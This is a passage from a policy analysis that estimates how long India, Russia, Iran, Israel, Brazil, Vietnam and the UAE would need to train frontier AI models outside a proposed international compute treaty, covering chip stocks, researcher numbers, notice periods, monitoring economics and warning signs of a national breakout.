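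Returning members of the diaspora would save two months at most. The figure of 105 is based on people coming back over about two years, so many would arrive after a one-year breakout had finished. Hiring advisers abroad is quicker. Kanchwala reports that Sarvam is opening an office in San Francisco and has appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, who previously worked with the French AI company Mistral, to advise on its frontier model.

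### How uncertain the result is

No state has attempted a breakout of this kind, so the ranges rest on judgement as well as arithmetic. The true figure for target B under denial has perhaps a one in four chance of being outside 7 to 20 months, and it is more likely to be above that range than below it.

The size of target B is part of the reason. DeepSeek's V4-Pro supports the figure of 10^25 FLOP. The Decoder reports that it uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and the research firm SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But if Moonshot used as much text for Kimi K3, which has about twice as many active parameters, K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the target has the same effect as halving the share of peak speed, so breakout time would rise to 19 months.

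An Indian team would also have to master Moonshot's newest methods. K3's design and training together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A team that could reproduce only K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much computation to get the same result. Moonshot has published a detailed report and some of its software, so a team should be less likely to be limited to K2's methods.

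Target C is even less certain. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90 per cent confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra relies on second-hand reports, so it is unlikely to qualify for the factor-of-3 grade. If the figure is ten times too high, the base-case chips could do the final run in seven and a half months. This is the only plausible error that would put target C within reach of India's present hardware, although the experiments would still take years.

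### Errors that spoil the estimate

Some mistakes change the answer by more than these uncertainties do, and most of them leave a visible sign.

The easiest mistake to make is counting onboarded chips as installed ones. In February 2026 PIB wrote of "the existing 38,000 plus high-end GPUs", which sounds like a stock of working, top-quality chips. Putting 38,231 H100s into the formula cuts target C's final run from 6.2 years to 2.1. The sign of this mistake is a national total with no installation date and no breakdown by chip type.

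An estimate that counts engineers as researchers includes no recruiting time, because a country with millions of engineers seems to have a team already. For target B, that lowers the middle estimate from 12 months to about nine. It also leaves out the greater danger that an inexperienced team will waste a year of chip time.

Breakout time can't be estimated by adding scores for talent and compute, because neither can replace the other. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that India's government often cites the country's third place in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking. That ranking combines many indicators into a weighted total, so a strong score for people can offset a weak one for infrastructure. This makes it useless for estimating breakout time, though it may be a fair way to compare national AI industries. A country with no chips could still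 get a respectable total, even though the training formula implies that it would never finish a training run.

The last mistake is to use an old frontier as the target. Its sign is a comparison with models that nobody would now choose for difficult work. For example, a reader commenting on the newsletter activatesignal argued that Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model "changes the implicit assumption that frontier AI requires hyperscaler-scale compute", partly because it reportedly beat DeepSeek's R1 on several tests. But R1 first appeared in January 2025, and Sarvam's larger model took less than a thousandth of the computation in target C.

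The mistake matters a lot because the frontier moves quickly. In February 2025, when the first model passed 10^26 FLOP, an analyst using that figure as the target could have concluded that 12,896 H100s would match the frontier in seven and a half months. By late 2026, the same chips would have needed six years to match the frontier. Open-weight models are growing too. In November, Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model yet, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

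## The same estimate for Russia, Iran, Israel, Brazil and Vietnam

Israel could probably match the best open-weight models (target B) in about a year, roughly as fast as India. Russia might match them as quickly if it can use the Western servers that reached it through India, but without them it would need four to five years. Brazil and Vietnam would take even longer unless they could import more chips. Nobody has published enough about Iran's chips to support an estimate.

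These figures come from a shorter version of the Indian calculation, in which target B took about 57 million hours of H100 time, most of it for experiments and failed runs. A single run just over the draft treaty's limit (target A) takes about 0.7 million hours. With 730 hours in a month,

months of chip time = H100-hours needed ÷ (H100-equivalents × 730)

Recruiting a team adds two to eight months for target B. The short version assumes that all of a country's chips can work on the same run, so it is slightly optimistic.

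The chip counts are the weakest part of these estimates. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its public database of more than 500 clusters covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. The chip stocks used here therefore come mostly from individual machines whose size is public, and the true totals are probably higher. Zeki's count of AI authors and inventors covers Israel and Brazil, but no comparable count exists for Russia, Iran or Vietnam.

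### Russia

Russia has very likely reached target A already. Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, launched GigaChat Ultra in March 2026, according to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026). A preview version from November 2025 had 702 billion parameters and used 36 billion of them for each token. The amount of training text it would need to pass the limit is

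10^24 ÷ (6 × 36 billion) ≈ 4.6 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on more than three times as much text, and it would be strange for a developer with less text than that to build a model as large as Sber's.

The core team seems to be small. *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sber's paper on its earlier models, credits three people with the main training and five with preparing the data, though it also thanks many unnamed technical teams.

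Russian programmers have a long record of doing well without good hardware. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes how Russia inherited one of the world's strongest mathematical schools, while its chip industry collapsed with the Soviet Union. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* cites an AI director at the software company Astra Group, who thinks Russian developers' focus on efficient algorithms could become a competitive strength. That may be true in the Russian market, but the focus on efficiency would help less with target B. The Chinese models that define it are already very efficient, so a Russian team would have to improve on Moonshot's methods to save any compute.

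The best public record of Russia's chips dates from late 2021, when the TOP500 list of supercomputers included four Russian machines, three at the internet company Yandex and one at Sber. They had about 4,600 Nvidia A100s in total, equal to about 1,400 H100s, which would need 56 months for target B.

Russia has certainly added chips since then. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 of Dell's best AI servers to Russia in five months, for $300 million. Each server holds eight accelerators, so the price was about $34,000 per chip. That is close to the normal price of an H100, which suggests that the servers had all their accelerators installed. If they all arrived and still work, Russia has at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the chip time for target B falls to under eight months. The estimate for Russia therefore depends mostly on a few shipments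 that the buyers had good reason to hide.

Tom's Hardware describes Sber's current chips as a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese chips and Russian ones that cannot yet compete. To try to make the Russian chips competitive, Sber paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9 per cent of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer. But Element makes parts for weapons and industry, and the most advanced chipmaking Russia is aiming for is 65 nanometres, well behind the 28-nanometre factory India is building.

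The Russian government's plans have been much larger than its purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports a scheme for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. One would be enough for target B, and all ten at full size would be enough for a nine-month run at target C (matching the leading laboratories). The scheme did not specify how Russia would get over 100,000 chips that it cannot legally buy.

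China is the more realistic supplier. Sber wants Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Huawei plans to produce 750,000 processors in 2026. Based on its announced speed, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so target B's final run would need 6,500 Ascends instead of 3,250 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of Huawei's planned output. The Chinese government could shorten Russia's breakout time by years by having Huawei supply them. But Russia would have to compete for the chips with ByteDance, which ordered $5.6 billion worth early in the year, and in May it was still unclear whether the Russian and Chinese leaders had agreed on anything that would lead to deliveries.

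Many Russian engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian industry association estimated in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already gone, according to Fortune (2022). The digital minister later put the number at about 100,000 for the whole year, a tenth of the industry, and said that most of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. Neither figure shows how many could train a large model. Some of the most capable left with Yandex's founder, whose company Nebius now rents out AI chips from Amsterdam. A July 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary names Nebius among several companies with Russian roots that prefer to operate elsewhere.

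bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* summarises a more pessimistic argument, by an analyst named Kiselev. On this view, Russia would fail even with enough chips and people, because nobody builds a great company where the powerful can take it away. Kiselev compares Russia with Iran, where sanctions in the 2010s produced a technology boom and members of the elite then seized the successful businesses.

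This argument is persuasive about commercial AI but less so about a breakout, which is a government project. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without independent courts, and Sber is already under state control. Bad institutions do more harm by driving people out, and a Russian government would probably find it very hard to get those people back.

### Iran

For Iran, three of the five inputs are missing. There is no credible public count of its AI chips or AI researchers, and no measure of how many of those researchers leave each year.

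One figure does show heavy emigration. BCG found 6,196 University of Tehran graduates with AI skills living abroad, enough to put the university on the same list of ten as the seven Indian ones. BCG's definition of AI skills is loose, and the figure leaves out every other Iranian university, including Sharif University of Technology, which many Iranians consider the country's best for engineering.

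The models Iranian developers have released suggest that their makers have few chips. The company Part AI made Dorna, a well-known Persian model, by further training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on Persian text. Adapting a model of that size takes a handful of GPUs. Iran may have better unreleased models, but there is no public evidence that anyone there has trained a large one from scratch.

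American sanctions forbid almost all sales of technology to Iran, so its government would have to smuggle chips or persuade China to supply them. Target A would take only 325 H100s for a 90-day run. These fit in 41 servers, under 4 per cent of the number of servers that Bloomberg traced to Russia. Iran has obtained aircraft parts and centrifuge components through front companies for decades, so it could plausibly get 41 servers, but it is impossible to tell whether it has done so.

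The war has made any earlier estimate for Iran useless. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in a war that began in February 2026. It does not cover damage to Iranian data centres or universities, and no public survey of that damage exists. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in the shorter war of June 2025, so an Iranian engineer who could work abroad would have an obvious reason to prefer that to a secret government AI project.

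Chips almost certainly determine Iran's breakout time for target B, since Iran is at least known to have the people it would need. But any estimate in months would rest on a made-up number of chips.

### Israel

Israel has 5,190 AI authors and inventors by Stanford HAI's figures, only a tenth as many as India. That is a lot for its population, at 52 per 100,000 people compared with 65 in the United States. About a third of them, or 1,700 people, hold a doctorate. This is 11 times the size of DeepSeek's technical team, so even a small country can have enough people for a project that needs 150.

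Many of these people also have unusually relevant experience. Nvidia employs about 5,000 people in Israel, where it designs the network equipment that connects accelerators into large clusters. Amazon's Israeli subsidiary Annapurna Labs helped design the Trainium chips on which Anthropic trains models, and Google and Meta have research offices in the country. There is no public count of how many of these employees have frontier experience. But the hardest people to find for an Indian breakout would probably be systems engineers who understand how large clusters fail, and Israel should have far more of them per head than any other country in this comparison.

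An Israeli company has probably passed target A too. AI21 Labs released Jamba 1.5 Large in 2024, with 94 billion active parameters. Its training would have passed 10^24 FLOP after 1.8 trillion tokens, and developers were routinely using several times that many tokens by then. AI21 has not said where the training chips were, so the model is better evidence of Israeli skill than of Israeli hardware.

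Israel's largest known block of chips belongs to Nebius, which grew out of Yandex and employs engineers who left Russia. Israel would need these chips for a breakout. They are in a data centre that Nebius opened in Israel in late 2025 with 4,000 Nvidia B200s, equal to about 9,200 H100s, and the Israeli government subsidises part of it as a national supercomputer. Reaching target B would take eight and a half months on those chips, or under five if the team wasted as little chip time as the Chinese company MiniMax. Recruiting would add two to four months, for a total of seven months to a little over a year.

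Nvidia also has a cluster of 2,048 H100s in Israel, but it uses the cluster for research and would have no reason to lend it to a project the American government opposed. Nebius lists its shares in New York and sells most of its computing power to American companies, so it would face the same pressure.

Israel has good access to new chips for now. It is on D:4, one of the lists of countries for which the United States restricts AI chips, but it is also on a list of friendlier states that have been exempt from the restrictions since 2023. No American government has had to decide whether to stop an Israeli AI project, but the United States has tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons since the 1960s, which suggests that it might choose not to stop one.

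Zeki's data show a small net loss to emigration in 2025, at 1.92 people a month, or 23 a year, about 0.4 per cent of the total. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, found that among high-tech workers in general, about 8,300, or 2.1 per cent of the workforce, left the country for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. Zeki's figures may lag behind the change, or AI researchers may have had better reasons to stay.

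Israel's breakout time for target B depends mainly on whether the foreign owners of the chips in Israel cooperate. If they refused, Israel would have to seize the machines, and many of the people best able to get them working again work for American companies.

### Brazil

Brazil has 11,100 AI authors and inventors, more than twice as many as Israel, and loses them at almost exactly the same rate as India. Its net outflow is 3.58 people a month, or 43 a year, which is 0.4 per cent of the group. Only 18 per cent, about 2,000 people, have a recorded doctorate. The true figure is probably higher, because Zeki puts 42 per cent of the Brazilian group in its "other" category for education, by far the largest share of any country it covers. Brazil also has the highest share of AI people who specialise in software engineering, 18 per cent, and their skills are useful for building training systems.

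Few Brazilian engineers have had the chance to train a large model. The best-known Brazilian models are the Sabiá series from Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas. Maritaca made Sabiá-3 by training an existing general-purpose model further on text about Brazil, so Sabiá-3 is weak evidence that a Brazilian team could train a comparable model from scratch.

An oil company's computer would be a good choice for a government in a hurry. Oil companies have long owned some of the world's largest private supercomputers, which a list of AI clusters could easily leave out. Petrobras, which the Brazilian state controls, installed Pégaso in 2022 to process seismic surveys. It has 2,016 A100s, equal to about 640 H100s, and could reach target A in a month and a half. For target B, it would need 15 months for the final run alone and ten years with the experiments included.

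Brazil's announced plans would soon give it far more than that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists two announced Brazilian data centres of 1.5 and 1 gigawatts. Filled with AI chips at 1.1 kilowatts each, they would hold about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, seven times what target C needs. The forecast warns that projects of this size outside the United States and Europe are less likely to go ahead as planned, and the announced capacity is of very little use until someone orders the chips.

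Brazil could buy those chips freely until 19 November 2026, when the new Bureau of Industry and Security rule made it one of the five countries that need licences. If the American government grants few licences, American companies, which are exempt, could fill the new sites while Brazilian companies fall behind.

With American licences, Brazil would be in much the same position as India. Buying 13,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $540 million at the price the Indian company Yotta expects to pay. The chips would arrive in four to seven months and run for another six, so target B would take about a year. Without licences, it would take ten years on Pégaso, which no government would attempt. Brazil's timeline therefore depends almost entirely on American permission, and Brazil lost its automatic right to buy only weeks ago.

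### Vietnam

Vietnam has been trying to get off the American lists that Brazil has just joined in practice. It is in Country Groups D:1 and D:3, but only D:1 matters for AI chips, since D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons.

In February 2026 President Trump met Vietnam's leader, To Lam, in Washington. According to Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Trump said he would instruct agencies to remove the country from the lists soon. Al-Monitor (2026) carried a Reuters report of the same promise, but Reuters took it from the Vietnamese government's website, so both accounts come from the Vietnamese government. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) says only that agencies would consider removing Vietnam.

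Vietnam was still on both lists in June, when it again asked to be removed, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026), a report from Russian state media. In late August a Vietnamese deputy prime minister met US officials including Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls. Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM meets with senior US officials* (2026) reports that the two countries were still negotiating a trade agreement. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule then restored licence requirements for the D:1 countries. There is no sign that Vietnam left that list beforehand, so its companies very probably need licences.

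They have nevertheless bought some good chips. FPT, Vietnam's largest technology company, opened an "AI factory" with Nvidia hardware that ranked 38th in the world on the June 2025 TOP500 list. Its measured speed implies about 1,000 chips of the H100's generation. These would reach target A in a month but need almost ten months for target B's final run, just over the nine-month limit for a single run. With experiments included, target B would take six and a half years.

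Vietnam has more than half a million IT workers by industry estimates, and the government wants to train 50,000 semiconductor engineers by 2030. Neither number is a good measure of Vietnam's ability to build AI. For example, an engineer who tests finished chips in an Intel plant near Ho Chi Minh City has valuable skills, but they don't help much with training a language model.

VinAI, a company in the Vingroup conglomerate, trained one of the best-documented Vietnamese models. The model, PhoGPT, came out in 2023 and had 3.7 billion parameters. VinAI trained it on 102 billion tokens, and one pass through that text would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a 400th of target A. Other Vietnamese companies have since released models, but no reliable comparison shows which is strongest.

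In 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm bought VinAI's generative AI unit, a few months after Nvidia bought VinBrain, Vingroup's medical AI company. Emigration counts would not include these losses, because an engineer can change employers without leaving Hanoi. The acquisitions are probably good for the engineers in peacetime, because they learn from a much larger company, but in a breakout Vietnam would have to hire them back from an American firm.

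Vietnam is short of both chips and experienced people, so importing chips alone would not bring it level with India. The chip shortage would be the larger obstacle at first, but a year or two after chips arrived, the lack of anyone who had trained a large model might matter more.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) started with money and electricity, and has obtained almost everything else from abroad. It has 3,090 AI authors and inventors, about 1,000 of whom have doctorates. Unlike Israel and Brazil, it gained people in 2025, at a net rate of 2.58 a month.

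In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the project came from an agreement between the two governments, with the Emirati company G42 leading a group of American partners. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country now uses, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

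*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete by December 2026. If filled with AI chips, they would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as companies have committed to the IndiaAI Mission. The UAE would then have about 17 authors and inventors per 1,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the earlier estimate for the United States, so its researchers and chips would be fairly balanced. That balance would be lost when the first full gigawatt opens, because the ratio would fall to only three or four per 1,000.

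### Moving people and moving chips

By these figures, the UAE has brought in chips far faster than researchers. It finished 200 megawatts of buildings 19 months after the announcement. Over the same period, a net gain of 2.58 authors and inventors a month adds up to 49 people. At that rate, doubling the country's total number of authors and inventors would take a century.

A wider definition of talent makes the UAE look stronger. BCG counted about 178,000 highly skilled people moving there in the year to August 2025, and ranked it among the top three destinations for people with AI skills. But a training team needs a few hundred people at most, and the UAE could have found 150 technical staff among the researchers it already had.

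The country's best-known model shows how quickly a small team can work once it has chips. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi that opened in 2020, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. Its training run took

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is nearly four times the limit for target A, and the institute did it three years before any building on the new campus was finished. It recruited many of its researchers from Europe and rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon's cloud. Soon afterwards, several of the model's main developers left to start the company Adaptive ML. Researchers recruited to Abu Dhabi from abroad may also leave for better jobs.

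Researchers can now work for the Emirati government without moving to Abu Dhabi, because its AI university, MBZUAI, opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025. This approach is cheap and quick, but the American government could close the laboratory at short notice.

Whether people or chips move faster therefore depends on how many of each a state needs. A few dozen experienced people can change countries in months, while a large data centre takes more than a year to build. Creating a research community of thousands takes longer than either. For target B, recruiting people to work with existing chips should be faster than importing chips. It also takes only about 15 good job offers, whereas a chip shipment needs a licence. This favours a state like the UAE over one like Brazil, provided that the government can actually use the chips.

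Most of the AI chips going to the UAE are not under its control. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the draft terms would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with only a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The first large approval for G42 itself, in November 2025, covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The final run for target C would take a year on those chips. It would take a little over five months on all the chips that could fit in the first two buildings, but the UAE would need Oracle and OpenAI to cooperate.

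Chips are also more vulnerable to bombing than people are. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces published what they said was a map of the campus site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Emirati authorities now plan to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground, according to The Straits Times. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. The war may also have hurt recruitment, but BCG's figures end before it began.

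### Whether these states form a group

The table counts only chips with a public record, except for the UAE, where the figure is the number of chips the first two buildings would hold if full. The times for target B include the time needed to run the chips but not the time needed to recruit people.

| State | AI authors and inventors (net flow a year) | Known H100-equivalents | Access to American chips | Known home-built model | Chip time for target B | What sets breakout time for target B |
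|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No figure | 1,400, or about 10,000 with reported shipments | Banned | GigaChat Ultra, probably over target A | 56 months, or under 8 | Hidden imports and Chinese supply |
| Iran | No figure | No figure | Banned | Small adapted models | Unknown | Chips |
| Israel | 5,190 (−23) | 9,200 | Good | Jamba 1.5 Large, probably over target A | 5 to 9 months | Cooperation of foreign owners |
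| Brazil | 11,100 (−43) | 640 | Licence needed since November 2026 | Sabiá-3, adapted from another model | 10 years | American licences |
| Vietnam | No figure | 1,000 | Licence very probably needed | PhoGPT, a 400th of target A | 6.5 years | Chips, then experience |
| UAE | 3,090 (+31) | Up to 180,000 | By agreement with the United States | Falcon 180B, over target A | Under a month | American consent |

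None of the five talent-rich candidates has a known stock of chips that could finish target C's final run in less than seven years, so an analyst who cared only about target C could reasonably group them together with India. They have much less in common at target A. Russia and Israel have probably passed it, Brazil and Vietnam have machines that could do it within weeks, and Iran's position is unknown.

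The five countries differ too much to treat as a group for target B, with chip time running from five months to ten years. Labelling them all "many engineers, few chips" would hide the fact that different governments can change each country's time. Washington could cut Brazil's to about a year by issuing licences, and Beijing could do much the same for Russia. The label is also hard to justify for most of them, because only Israel and Brazil have a published count of researchers to compare with their chips, and Israel's known chips could finish target B's final run in about a month.

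## What the estimates mean for an agreement

An agreement between the leading powers could probably survive without India for some years, as long as the members stopped selling India chips. With the chips it has now, India would need more than six years just for the final training run of a model that matches those of the leading laboratories (target C). Even under an embargo, it could match the best open-weight models (target B) in about a year. That alone would add little danger, since anyone can already download models that good. The members would have more reason to worry about the same developers' later work, because better methods could eventually let them reach target C with the same chips.

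### The four-month notice period

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that members can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke includes the right to leave mainly because states outside the agreement might build frontier AI, and would not recommend that right if none of them had a realistic chance of doing so.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, which leaves India, Israel, Brazil, Vietnam, Russia and Iran as possible outsiders. In the case that Finke treats as representative, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. A member that notices can announce its withdrawal, but must respect the limit until the notice period ends. To stay ahead, the member needs that period to end before the outsider's data centre is ready. The fastest frontier data centre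 took about four months to build, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a survey that Finke cites. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and the START nuclear treaty of 1991 required six months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement with the 10^24 FLOP limit, wants 12 months, during which the departing state must help to neutralise its own large clusters. The two proposals differ because Finke wants members to be able to restart quickly if an outsider threatens to overtake them, while the MIRI team wants members to stop the outsider.

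Four months is much too short for India, which would need about 15 months to prepare a site for target C and install the chips. Adding training time doesn't change the comparison, because the departing member would need about as long to train a better model.

The members can't set a different notice period for each outsider, so they have to base it on the fastest one. The United Arab Emirates has already finished buildings that could hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A state with empty buildings like those could install chips in three weeks to three months, so even four months' notice would be too long. Members can protect themselves against that only by controlling the chips.

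The argument also holds only if the limit is high. For this calculation, Finke assumes a limit of roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under the MIRI team's much lower limit, India would already have the chips and the buildings, and no notice period would be short enough. Exceeding that limit would also matter less, because the members would still have the far stronger models they trained before the agreement.

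### Whether members could see the chips coming

Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's purchases, but acknowledges that large-scale monitoring of compute could change this. The assumption is too pessimistic for target C, even without new monitoring. India would need nearly seven times as many chips as Yotta's $2 billion order included, and it would have to buy them from a few companies that mostly know who their customers are.

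The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make such an order even harder to hide, because inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared site. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, and the agreement's council could cap world production to prevent stockpiling. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands took part, a non-member would have almost nowhere else to get chips.

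The assumption is much more reasonable for a few thousand chips. The servers that reached Russia through an Indian drug company probably held nearly three times as many chips as target B's final run needs, and the public learned of the shipments only afterwards. India already has enough chips for target B, but a shipment of that size could by itself give Brazil or Vietnam enough for the final run.

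Members could also detect a purchase and have no grounds to object to it. Indian companies can buy chips legally until an agreement takes effect, and a government that expects to stay outside the agreement has good reason to encourage these purchases during negotiations. An embargo that began after Reliance had filled the first part of its Jamnagar site with AI chips would protect members far less than one that began today.

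### How long an agreement holds

Gan explains that an agreement can fail even if everyone complies at first, because computing capacity keeps growing during a pause. That leaves less time to respond to a secret restart. In Gan's example, the time falls from 12 months to under six over two years.

Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If the rival catches it in time, both end up racing and it gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if the probability *p* of being caught in time satisfies

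1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5, so *p* ≥ 32 per cent

A shorter window leaves less time to catch a cheater, so keeping *p* at 32 per cent takes more monitoring. If monitors make *m* discoveries a month on average and the window lasts *w* months, then *p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*), and *mw* has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 discoveries a month. The shortest window that works is therefore

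0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's window falls below that length after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and a window of about 3.5 months is enough. The agreement then holds for at least 31.8 months, when only about four months of the planned 36-month pause remain. That is too little time for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts.

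| Change to Gan's example | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these months are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The standard for "holding" is also low. When *p* is 32 per cent, a cheater succeeds about two times in three, and the agreement survives only because the consequences of being caught are bad enough to deter cheating. Governments that feared extinction would surely want better odds. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three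 times what either country would pay for.

When a state starts with few chips, the members have more time before it could build frontier AI. If they also refuse to sell it more chips, that time shrinks only as AI methods improve.

The table shows how long target C's final run would take on India's 12,896 H100s if methods kept cutting the computation needed to a third each year, and how long it would take if they improved half as fast.

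| Years since the pause began | Methods improve at the past rate | Methods improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 9 days | 5 months |

Experiments and failed runs would multiply these times by about eight if India's team used its chips as the Chinese company Z.ai does. Even then, five years of progress at the past rate would cut the chip time for target C to under three months.

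If a chip-poor state stays outside, the members' safety over a five-year agreement depends mostly on whether training methods keep improving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks such a state would need many years to cancel out the members' chip advantage through its own research. That is plausible if the draft agreement's ban on research into better training methods works, but less so if members' researchers keep publishing or if AI systems that outsiders already have can do much of the research. Gan also finds that slowing the spread of knowledge matters more than slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

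### Talent flight

Some of the people who know the best methods might leave the member states. An agreement that bans frontier research would end the careers of many researchers in California, and a country outside the agreement could offer to let them continue their work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a small number of them could make a large difference to an outside country's program. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds.

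India would be an obvious destination for researchers who lost their jobs under an agreement. About 200 Indians with frontier experience may work abroad, and a breakout for target B needs perhaps 15 such people. Most Chinese researchers stayed in the United States through years of political pressure, but they had excellent jobs there, many of which an agreement would remove. Engineers on H-1B visas who are laid off usually have 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, so the American government could unintentionally send experienced Indians home. It could avoid much of this at little expense by giving them permanent residence.

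The MIRI team gives no data on how many researchers would move. The best precedent is the collapse of the Soviet Union, when thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay or status. Western governments worried that Iran or North Korea would hire them, and in 1994 helped set up the International Science and Technology Center to fund peaceful work for them. In a survey published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber found that about a fifth of 602 Russian scientists would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing.

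Surveys probably overstate how many people would move to Pyongyang, and few are known to have done so. Bangalore would be far more attractive, especially to someone with parents there.

The draft agreement includes several measures to prevent this. Members would track where former AI researchers work and pay them to do safer research. They would also forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, so an American who joined an Indian laboratory could face arrest on returning home. The threat of arrest would be weaker against an Indian citizen who had moved back to India permanently.

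The main reply to worries about talent flight is that these researchers would still lack chips, which is a good reply for target C in the near term. If half of the 200 returned, India would have about 150 experienced people, and recruiting for target B would take under two months instead of four. This would shorten target B from 12 months to about nine, but target C's final run would still take 6.2 years.

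The reply gets weaker over time, because the people most likely to find better methods are the ones the agreement would put out of work. A hundred of them in Bangalore with 20,000 idle chips could run many small experiments. They would also bring unpublished knowledge. The estimate for target C depends on such knowledge, because its 10^27 FLOP is the size of a run that used OpenAI's own methods.

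### Signs of a breakout

Inspectors could not enter a data centre without permission in a country that had not signed the agreement, so other states would have to rely on trade records, satellite images, intelligence and word of mouth. The table lists five signs, starting with the one that gives the most warning. The warning times are rough and based on the estimates for India.

| Sign | Target | Warning before a finished model | Main weakness |
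|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip orders | C | 18 months or more | Companies place similar orders for ordinary reasons |
| New power connections | C | 6 to 18 months | The state could divert power from a factory |
| One user takes over many providers' chips | B | 8 to 11 months | Most of the chips are idle, so few people would notice |
| Experts return from abroad | B | 4 to 8 months | Profiles go out of date, and people move for many reasons |
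| Known researchers fall silent | B | Up to 6 months | Companies already publish little |

Chip orders come first because a government that expects an embargo would try to buy before anyone suspected its plans. It would then need about 15 months to get the chips running and three more for the final training run. A new substation could be visible for nearly as long. If the government instead diverted power from an aluminium smelter, observers might not notice until the site was nearly ready.

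A breakout for target B needs no new chips or power, so the first sign would be a change in who uses the existing chips. Cloud companies might stop offering GPUs through the IndiaAI portal, or a foreign tenant such as Nvidia might lose access to the machines it rents. But a careful government would take idle chips first and leave Nvidia's alone.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Detecting a secret AI project this way would be much harder, because an engineer who stops writing papers has usually just joined a company, and papers submitted earlier keep appearing for months.

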